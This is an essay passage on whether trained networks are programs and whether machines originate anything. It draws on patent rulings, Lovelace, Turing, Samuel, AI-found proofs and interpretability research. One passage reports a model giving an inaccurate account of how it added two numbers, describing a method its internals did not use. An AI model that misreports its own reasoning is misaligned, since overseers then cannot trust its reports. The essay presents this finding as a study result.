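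The justices applied the same reasoning to training. In their view, the initial network and the training data "wholly determined" the final weights, and it didn't matter that no human could have predicted them. They quoted a 2022 decision in which a board of the European Patent Office had said much the same about a Mitsubishi network, though the board accepted that the programmer "may not understand the significance of its individual parameters".

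This is right but incomplete. The weights also depend on the data, much of which comes from people who weren't programming anything, such as someone describing a song as sad and relaxing. Determining a result is also different from choosing it. Someone who defines pi as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter fixes its millionth decimal place without having any view on what that digit should be. Whether such a result still counts as something people put into the machine is a separate question. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early draughts program that learned from experience, disputed it with Wiener in 1960.

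### What the case settled

The company won the appeal even though the court found that the network was a program. The justices abandoned the test that British courts had used since 2006 and adopted the European one, under which a claim that involves any hardware, however ordinary, isn't a claim to a program "as such". The company's claims passed this test because a network has to run on hardware, and the claims also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. The application went back to the patent office, which still had to decide whether the invention was new and inventive.

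The Supreme Court told the office to disregard any features that don't contribute to an invention's technical character, but declined to explain in detail how. Bell's *Emotional Perception* (2026) describes an examiner trying two methods and finding nothing both new and inventive under either. GJE's *Emotional Perception* (2026), an account by a firm of patent attorneys, describes a further report of 28 May. In the examiner's opinion, neither running a network on a computer nor giving a listener a better recommendation had the required technical effect. The examiner struck out the features that didn't count, including the training on pairs of tracks, which was the central idea of the invention. That left a processor that could run and train networks, a memory, a communications network and a user's device.

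The office has since refused the application again. Bell's law firm, Brabners, says the reason was the lack of an inventive step. World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* reported on 2 October 2026 that the company's counsel had accused the office of "archaic thinking".

The Hearing Officer and the courts barely disagreed about how the network worked. They all knew that people had set up the training and that nobody had written the weights by hand. Mann still decided that the trained network was not a program, while the others decided that there was one. They disagreed mainly about the meaning of some words in a 1973 treaty. The UK Supreme Court gave "computer" a wide meaning partly because a patent treaty ought to cover technologies that nobody had thought of when it was drafted. That is a good reason to read the treaty that way, but it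 gives people outside patent law no reason to use "program" in the same sense, and it doesn't show whether anybody intended what a network does.

### Is training like compiling?

The most interesting argument in the case compares a network's weights to compiled code. Programmers usually write source code, which people can read, and software called a compiler turns it into machine code, which is hard for people to follow. Birss pointed out in the Court of Appeal that a computer therefore already produces the instructions that ordinary computers run. If compiled code is still a program, weights can't be disqualified from being one just because a computer produced them. The UK Supreme Court repeated the point.

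The analogy works for Birss's purpose, because a word processor is still a program after someone compiles it. Treating training as a kind of compiling, with the data and the objective as the source code and the weights as the machine code, would go further than Birss did. It would make the developers the authors of whatever the model does, just as programmers are the authors of a compiled program. That would be true only if training preserved what people had specified, as a compiler does.

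Some compilers speed up the earlier program, which adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, by replacing the repeated additions with a multiplication along the lines of n × (n + 1) / 2. The machine code then looks nothing like what the programmer wrote. But the formula alone would give the wrong result for −3, so the compiler also has to add a check for negative numbers. Wherever the source code and the rules of the language determine the result, the compiled program must give that result, or the compiler has a bug.

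Training comes with no such guarantee. It often fails to reproduce even the examples exactly. The recommender's two sets of distances match only approximately, and the developers stop training when they judge the match good enough. The larger difference is in what happens with new inputs, which even a model with two adjustable numbers can show.

Let the model be y = a × x + b, and let the only training example again have input 2 and label 6. Any values for which 2a + b = 6 fit it perfectly. The squared error is (2a + b − 6)², and its slope for a is always twice its slope for b, because a is multiplied by the input 2. So whatever the error, gradient descent changes a by twice as much as b. That fact, together with the starting values, determines where training ends:

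| Starting values | Values after training | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | a = 2.4, b = 1.2 | 6 | 13.2 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | a = 2.2, b = 1.6 | 6 | 12.6 |

Both rows use the same code, data and objective, and both models fit the example perfectly. They give different answers for 5, and nothing that anybody specified makes either answer correct. The Supreme Court listed the starting values among the things that determine the weights, and the answer is fixed if they count as part of the specification. But a developer who lets a random number generator pick them can hardly claim to have specified 13.2.

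Source code does not always fully determine how a compiled program behaves, because some programming languages leave the result of certain operations undefined. Two compilers may then legitimately produce programs that behave differently from the same code. Programmers try to avoid these cases, but a trained network normally handles inputs for which nobody supplied an answer.

The difference also shows when something goes wrong. If a compiled program misbehaves, an engineer can check the source code to find out whether the programmer or the compiler made the mistake. If the recommender follows a lullaby with a military march, its developers can judge the output by asking people to describe both tracks and measuring how badly the network misplaced them. But they have no written account of how the network was supposed to reach its output, so they can't look up the step that failed.

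Timetabling software is a closer comparison. A school enters its rooms, its teachers and a list of rules, and the software searches for a timetable that breaks none of them. The school set the requirements, but nobody there decided that chemistry would be at nine on Tuesday. The comparison still slightly overstates how much people specify in training, since the school's rules apply to every lesson, while training examples cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a network may receive.

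### What "it merely executes a program" establishes

A language model only executes a program, in the sense of "program" that the Supreme Court adopted. Given the weights, the rest of the code, the input and any random numbers used to pick words, every step of the calculation is fixed. A model therefore cannot break free of its programming in this sense. A chatbot that insults a customer executes its program as exactly as a polite one does. The insult may go against what the developers wanted, or even against a written request they placed before the conversation, but the computer produced it with the same weights and the same kind of arithmetic as any other reply.

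That does not mean anyone chose the insult or saw it coming. When a payroll program does something, one can usually infer that somebody decided it should, because somebody wrote the relevant line. A trained network may have no such line, so one has to find out whether the developers trained the model on examples of the behaviour, rewarded it, or saw it in testing and released the model anyway. When a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, for example, it is often doing what its developers deliberately trained it to do, even though none of them could say which weights are involved.

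Thorpe was right that people define the problem and the training method, and those choices matter when somebody has to answer for the outcome. Those who say that models are grown can overlook this and conclude that because nobody wrote the weights, nobody had much to do with the result. In the recommender, people decided that tracks with similar descriptions should end up close together. If the trained network places slow pieces with a heavy bass near other sad music, that connection came from the recordings and the words people used to describe them. The company can take credit for a method that finds such connections, even if it didn't know about this one.

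## The argument that nothing comes out that was not put in

People who think a computer can only give back what somebody put into it often cite Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

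Lovelace thought that people had to supply the engine's method, but that it might well return an answer nobody knew. In another note she pointed out that the engine could solve a problem that nobody had solved, as long as somebody knew which operations to go through. She hoped it would settle calculations that defeated people. For example, astronomers had computed about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, but their results agreed exactly on only about a third of them.

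### Turing's replies

A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing took up Lovelace's remark as an objection to thinking machines, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought she had only described the machines she had evidence about, which left open what later ones might do. He then considered stronger versions of the objection. One was that a machine could never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Another was that a machine could never surprise us, and he replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency."

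Turing admitted that machines surprised him mostly because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that two voltages were the same, forget that he had assumed it, and then be astonished by the result. This is poor evidence of originality, since his own mistakes caused the surprise. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. That is true, but a book can surprise its readers without having originated anything, because an author wrote it.

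Turing's better reply was that people see very few of the consequences of what they know. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were so, working out consequences would be worthless, and a machine that did nothing else would deserve no credit. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to study its outputs and predict the next one.

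Turing also proposed building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where programmers try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given such a machine, he thought it strange to say that machines can only do what we know how to order them to do.

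### The draughts program

Ten years later, two experts on learning machines argued about this in *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected outright the common saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. His main evidence was the draughts programs that beat their own programmers. He thought these programs showed originality in their tactics, and even in how they weighted the parts of their strategy.

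Wiener objected to the saying partly because people inferred from it that a machine made by people must always remain under their control. He conceded that people might eventually understand how any machine they built behaves. But a machine can act much faster than people can work out what it is doing, so they may understand it too late. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before the owner realised that it should have stopped.

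Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a draughts program of this kind, replied that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." He attributed any intentions it seems to have to the programmer, either directly or as "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer."

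Samuel and Wiener agreed about how well the programs played. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours to play better than its programmer. He also described in detail what he had put into the program.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it might reach. To do this, it measured several features of the position, multiplied each by a weight, and added the results. Samuel supplied the rules of draughts, the method of looking ahead and the procedure for learning. He also fixed how the program counted pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men, because this defined its goal. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of this count, the program would have learned to play better and better at giving its pieces away.

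He then gave it a list of 38 other features that might matter, such as how freely each side could move. He did not specify how much each one mattered, or even whether it was good or bad to have. The program used 16 of them at a time and kept 22 in reserve. After each move it compared the score it had given an earlier position with a new score based on looking ahead from the current one. If the old score was 4 and the new one was 10, the program had probably undervalued the earlier position, so it gave more weight to the features that had counted in that position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. When a feature repeatedly proved a poor guide, the program moved it to the end of the reserve list and tried another.

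In the first 28 practice games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost first place and later regained it with their signs reversed, so what had counted as an advantage now counted as a disadvantage, or vice versa. By the end, the program played better than average, though it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

| | What Samuel supplied | What the program found |
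|---|---|---|
| Rules of draughts | All of them | Nothing |
| Goal | To win, judged mainly by pieces | Nothing |
| Features | A list of 38 | Which 16 to use at a given time |
| Signs and weights | Only those for pieces | Those for the other features |

Samuel's program could not add features to its list. He wanted it to invent its own, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. He had also failed to define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use, and he had found some of the listed features more or less by accident. Because the program was limited to the features he listed, it supports the saying more than today's networks do, since training can produce features, such as edge detectors, that nobody listed.

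Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and said people who shared this view were "flaying the computer for man's failings." By then he expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do. He defended the saying because he cared about who should get the blame, not because he thought little of computers.

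### The argument in three premises

Samuel's position can be written as an argument:

1. The machine follows rules.
2. People supplied the rules and the data, or supplied rules for making further rules.
3. Whatever follows from what people supplied is theirs.

If all three are true, whatever comes out of the machine belongs to the people who supplied its rules and data.

The premise that machines follow rules is true of a trained network, in the sense the UK Supreme Court gave to "program". Turing explained that a machine can follow fixed rules and still learn because learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules for learning stay the same. A neural network's weights are temporary rules of this kind. Samuel himself made an exception for malfunctions, and random numbers might be another, since nobody chooses them if they come from electrical noise. But this hardly helps the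 other side, since nobody thinks dice are creative for producing random numbers.

The American Scholar presents a modern version of the argument, in which computers still do only what we know how to order them to do because every order comes down to simple operations on 1s and 0s. This is accurate only in the sense that people supply the basic operations. Someone who teaches a child the alphabet likewise supplies the letters but does not determine what the child will write with them.

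The premise that people supply the rules and data is true only if "people" includes a great many of them. Samuel wrote about "the human programmer", and one programmer did supply most of what went into his program. Today's systems also depend on outsiders, from the spammers whose emails trained Graham's filter to the millions of writers whose text trained a language model. Some data have no author. If a network finds a pattern in a century of temperature readings, the pattern came from the weather, and people only passed the readings on to the computer.

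Samuel's program also made some of its own data by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero later did to learn Go. A defender of the saying can reply that these games followed from rules that people supplied. The reply is fair, but the argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that whatever follows from what people supplied is also theirs.

That claim is true if "theirs" means only that people's work caused the result. Marks (2022) seems to have this sense in mind in *Machines with Minds?*, where he says that computer programs sometimes surprise him too, but that their answers always result from their programming. Few people would deny this, but, as with the 3 in the one-weight model, it doesn't show that anybody intended or foresaw the result.

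Samuel wanted to show more than that, and his remark about subsidiary intentions is the best argument for it. Someone who sends a friend out for the cheapest flour in town intends the friend to buy whichever bag is cheapest, even though the sender doesn't know which one it is. Similarly, Samuel wanted his program to win, so if a certain weight on freedom of movement helped it win, he can reasonably say that the weight carried out his intention.

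This works only when the result serves the goal. In Samuel's early tests, bad play by an opponent often misled the program's learning. A blunder raised the program's score, which the program could treat as evidence that it had undervalued its earlier position. This followed exactly from Samuel's rules but served none of his purposes, so he changed the rules to reduce the problem. In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner asked for maximum productivity and got it, but never intended the bankruptcy that followed.

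If "theirs" means that people already knew the result, the claim is false, for the reason Turing gave. A contributor to Creative Computing (1977) likewise argued that it is wrong to assume that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do.

If the claim is meant to settle who should get the credit, it would also deny mathematicians credit for most of their theorems, because they work from axioms that other people wrote down and methods that teachers passed on. Samuel anticipated this problem. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He thought that people differ from machines because they have a will, but this is a further premise that needs its own defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The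 Turing Test* points out that biology and genetic inheritance constrain people much as a program constrains a computer. It adds that if the program were complex enough, it would be hard to say whether the two kinds of constraint were different.

### The limit on information

The saying is true in one exact sense. In information theory, a branch of mathematics, the mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one of them reduces our uncertainty about the other. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness always reports the result correctly, each report holds one bit of information about the toss. If the witness is right only nine times in ten, a report holds about 0.53 bits.

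If a clerk writes down what the witness says and gets it wrong one time in ten, the written record is right 82% of the time, because either both were right or their mistakes cancelled out. The record holds about 0.32 bits of information about the coin. A perfect clerk could raise this to 0.53, but no clerk could raise it further, because the clerk knows nothing about the coin except what the witness says.

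This is an example of the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, D the data and M a model computed from the data. If M depends on W only through D, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D),

where I stands for mutual information. In words, a model computed from data holds no more information about the world than the data did, however long the training or clever the method.

For this to apply, "data" has to include everything that brings information about the world into the model. Samuel's list of features counts, because he chose it using what he knew about draughts. Rewards count too. Turing noticed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of them.

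The saying is therefore right about facts that the data leave open. A model can't work out the result of a fair coin toss that left no trace in its data, no matter how well it reasons. But the limit depends on all the data together and may be far above what any one person knows. A model trained on the notes of ten thousand doctors could hold more information about a rare disease than any one of them does. The inequality applies whether the data came from people or from thermometers, so it can't show that what the model learned came from people.

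Mutual information also ignores the computation needed to extract the information. The number 8,633 is the product of exactly one pair of primes, so in the mathematical sense, anyone who knows the number has complete information about the pair. But most people wouldn't know that the primes are 89 and 97 until they or a calculator had worked them out.

In draughts, too, the rules determine the best move in every position, so they already contain all the information about perfect play. Samuel estimated that following every possible line of play would take about 10²¹ centuries, even at three billion choices a second. His program's skill added no information to the rules, but the program still played better than the person who had typed them in.

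### Proofs that nobody had

By this measure, a theorem adds no information to its axioms either. If the axioms are true, the theorem must be true too, so proving it rules out no possibility that the axioms left open.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called the proof "unreadable to humans."

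This result relied on axioms and training code that people had written, and on the huge amount of human mathematics the model had learned from. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in a remark that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." But nobody had put in a proof, because mathematicians had looked for one for 167 years without finding it. Language models do sometimes repeat text memorised from their training data, and the saying is true of those cases, but this proof was not there to memorise.

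If the proof was "in" the axioms all along, so was every other proof from those axioms, including the ones people found without a computer. A more careful objection is that Claude only combined techniques from the mathematics it had learned from. That may be largely right, but human mathematicians also build on techniques they have read about, and we don't usually credit their proofs to the people they read.

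Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as towns that need electricity. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the three credit the main ideas to an OpenAI model and describe their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying them.

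If whatever follows from what people supplied is theirs, these ideas must belong to somebody. The authors say they didn't come up with them. OpenAI's engineers supplied a general training method that isn't specific to spanning trees. The researchers whose papers the model learned from had worked on the problem without finding this solution. One could divide the ideas among all these people, but as far as anyone can tell, none of them had thought of the ideas before the model produced them.

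This shows that a result can follow entirely from what people supplied and still be new to all of them, but not that the model has a will, the claim Samuel most wanted to deny.

### The Lovelace Test

Some philosophers and computer scientists accept that machines produce unexpected results but deny that this is enough for originality. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), proposed a stricter standard. They objected to Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because it encouraged programmers to build systems that trick people. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) raises the same worry, that a machine that sounds human may only show how cunning its creators are.

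*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) sets out the three conditions of the 2001 test. First, the machine must produce some output. Second, it must do so by a process it can repeat, so a hardware fault doesn't count. Third, its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how it produced the output. The last condition is meant to rule out surprises like those Turing got from his own careless arithmetic. Bringsjord and his colleagues called Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because computers can surprise us without originating anything.

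The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people originate something in almost every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. It leaves open whether a computer could do the same. Chatbots now do this routinely, so anyone who still denies that they originate anything must mean something more demanding by "originate".

Riedl reports a criticism that the 2001 test is impossible to pass, because anyone able to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. On this view, even the designer of a learning system could work out what data would have led to the output. This was easier to believe before large language models. Whether such a model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. No program can ever pass if a complete record of every multiplication is enough. If the designer has to give an account that a person can follow, language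 models pass constantly, even when they write something as ordinary as a thank-you letter.

A deeper problem with the test is that not knowing how something came about doesn't make it original. If a network mistakes a photograph of a muffin for a dog and its engineers can't explain why, that doesn't make the mistake creative. A composer's melody also wouldn't become less original if scientists explained exactly how the composer's brain had produced it. Yet under the test, a machine's output could stop being original just because a researcher had worked out how the machine produced it.

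Understanding a result is also different from understanding how somebody arrived at it. Khanna, Putterman and Song could simplify and clarify the spanning-tree algorithm, so they understood the result. That doesn't mean they, or the engineers who trained the model, could explain how the model produced the ideas. Someone who understands an idea can judge whether it is new by comparing it with earlier ideas, even without knowing how it was produced.

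Riedl's version of the test leaves out the designer's ignorance. A human judge chooses a type of work, such as a story, and adds whatever requirements they like. Riedl's example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee makes sure that an average person could do the task. The judge keeps adding requirements until the machine fails, and its score is how far it gets on average across many judges. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) treats a performance at least as good as an average person's as compelling evidence of intelligence.

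In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story-writing program could pass his test. A chatbot can now write the story about the talking cat in seconds. But the test measures only what a machine can do, so a program would get the same score whether or not its author understood every line.

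## What researchers find inside trained networks

A test of outputs alone, such as Riedl's, can't always distinguish a program that has stored its answers from one that works them out. Asking new questions helps, but large language models have learned from so much text that it is hard to be sure which questions are new to them. Researchers can also look inside the network, and they have worked out almost exactly what one very small network does.

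### A network that learned to add

On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine is two, because the count starts again at twelve. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do the same with the 113 numbers from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The researchers used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, for training and kept the rest for testing.

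The network was a transformer, the architecture behind chatbots, but with only one layer and 512 neurons. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 55 comes after 54. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody gave the network the rules of addition either.

At first the network memorised the training pairs. It soon got them all right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. At this stage it was a good example of a network that only gives back what people put in. The researchers kept training it on the same examples, and after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network was now using sines and cosines to add.

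### Why sines and cosines can add

If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, they are about 3.19 degrees apart, which puts 55 at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2. These angles add up to 401.4 degrees, a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, and 13 is at 41.4 degrees. Because a full turn leads back to the start, subtracting 113 is unnecessary.

We can describe a position on the circle with two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle. The angle-addition formulas then give the position of the sum:

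cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosines for 55 and 71 are −0.997 and −0.692, and their product is 0.690. The sines are 0.083 and −0.722, and their product is −0.060. Subtracting the second product from the first gives 0.750, the cosine of 41.4 degrees. The network can therefore add two numbers by multiplying and adding their sines and cosines, and its layers do this approximately.

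The network still has to turn the position back into a number. For each possible answer, it uses another formula of the same kind to calculate the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. But on a single circle, the neighbouring answers, 12 and 14, would each score almost as high, at 0.998.

The trained network avoids this problem by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. On the first circle, 12 and 14 score only 0.71, but 21 scores 0.998 because it is eight jumps of 14 places from 13, and those 112 places are almost a full turn. On the circle with jumps of 35, 21 scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 13 would total 5 and 21 would total about 1.4.

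### How the researchers checked

People can find patterns in almost anything, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account in several ways. Of the 56 circles the network could have used, only six showed up strongly in the weights that convert each number into internal values, and the later parts of the network made significant use of just five. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single circle accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. The quantities that the final weights extract from the neurons closely matched the cosine and sine of the sum, which explained 93% to 98% of their variation.

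They then removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five circles made the network's predictions much worse, but removing everything else improved them, reducing the loss by 70%. This improvement is the best evidence for their explanation of how the network works, because removing the parts missing from a mistaken explanation would be very unlikely to improve the predictions.

Once they knew the final method, the researchers could look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the five circles played no part. Over the next 8,000, the network increasingly depended on them, although its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. The memorised answers faded and the accuracy jumped only after that. Someone watching only the test scores would have thought the network learned to add suddenly, but it had been building up the method for most of the training.

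The change happened because of weight decay, a part of training that keeps pushing all the weights towards zero. Memorising thousands of separate answers requires larger weights than using the circles, so weight decay favours the circles. Without it or something similar, the networks never learned the general method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes later work by Varma and others that treats grokking as a competition between the two solutions. They used this theory to predict, correctly, that a network could also go back to memorising.

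People influenced the result by choosing weight decay, but nobody told the network to use circles. The task doesn't dictate a single method either. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that transformers trained on modular addition learn one of two methods, which researchers call "Clock" and "Pizza". Nobody wrote the procedure that Nanda's network ran, but people now understand it about as well as they understand most software. Reaching that understanding took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with a single task.

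### How a commercial model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate part of it, using 30 million "features", which are units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They could then diagram which features influenced which others for a given prompt. Because the diagram describes the imitation, they checked it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and seeing whether the output changed as expected.

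When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel routes. One makes a rough estimate, in which features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other computes only the sum's last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together the routes produce 95.

The last-digit step relies on memory, since the model has in effect learned the addition table for single digits, as children do. But the model also uses this table in texts that contain no written sum. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Storage and calculation are hard to separate here, because the model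 looks up a stored fact as one step in working out a date.

The researchers then asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but their diagram showed the model using a different one. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. People can also be wrong about how they think, but the example shows that asking a model how it did something is a poor way to find out.

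Some answers come from a stored association and a chain of reasoning at once. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the intermediate step. The model also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model considers possible rhymes before it writes a line. They had expected it to choose each word as it came and find a rhyme only at the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with a line about a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green"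 as the planned rhyme in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

Choosing a rhyme in advance is surprising behavior for a model because the first stage of training scores it only on predicting the next word, and nobody wrote a routine for planning rhymes. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some plans.

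The method gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper mostly presents these successes. Even in those cases, they say they uncovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The diagrams also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary for general readers, the company says that models learn strategies that "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

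### How much a model can memorise

How much text a model has memorised is hard to measure, because a model can complete a sentence correctly without having stored it. Anyone who knows English can finish "the cat sat on the". In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only do well on them by memorising. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure alongside an earlier estimate, by Allen-Zhu and Li, of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight.

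At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with ten billion weights could hold 36 billion bits, or 4.5 gigabytes. If it were trained on ten trillion words, that would be about one bit for every 280 words, far too little to store the text. Morris and colleagues tested models with up to 1.5 billion weights, so applying their figure to larger ones is an extrapolation, but the figure would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change the conclusion.

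They also trained models on larger and larger amounts of ordinary text. The models memorised until they were full, then began to generalise and stored less about particular passages. Nanda's network also memorised before it generalised, but weight decay pushed it to generalise, while these models were pushed by having more text than they could hold.

A model that stores an average of one bit per 280 words can still store some passages better than others. At a generous 20 bits a word, a 300-word song takes up perhaps 6,000 bits, which fewer than 2,000 weights can hold. A model with billions of weights has room for thousands of songs, and popular lyrics appear on many web pages.

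### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost exactly, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The Munich court agreed on 11 November 2025. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court found OpenAI had copied the lyrics, in the legal sense, both inside the models and when the models delivered them to users.

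A model stores no text that anyone could read by opening a file. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court thought this made no difference, because people could still get the songs out of the models even though they were stored as probability values. This seems sensible, since an MP3 file also contains only numbers, from which software can rebuild a sound wave.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached what looks like the opposite result in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), which concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model didn't store any of Getty's photographs. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she called its weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

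The court wasn't asked to decide whether models contain their training data, though people sometimes cite its ruling as a finding that they don't. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that both sides agreed that the weights held no visual information from the training pictures. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty instead argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights would have involved infringement. The judge rejected this argument. The two courts considered different models and different evidence, so both could be right about the facts.

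Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal in London as pending. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI announced an appeal in Munich, and that case was still under appeal when the German music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* on 31 July 2026. *KI-Urteil* reports that the same Munich court had by then ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, though that judgment isn't final either.

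A model that can reproduce a lyric may also work out sums that appear nowhere in its training text, so we can infer little about how it produced one answer from evidence that it copied another.

### Neurons that make sense

Lindsey and colleagues built a second network because the first network's neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One famous neuron, in a network that classified images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which holds that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, a researcher would learn very little from knowing that a neuron was active.

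In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view, rejected it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to both better tools and newer models.

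According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had started with one job and added related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

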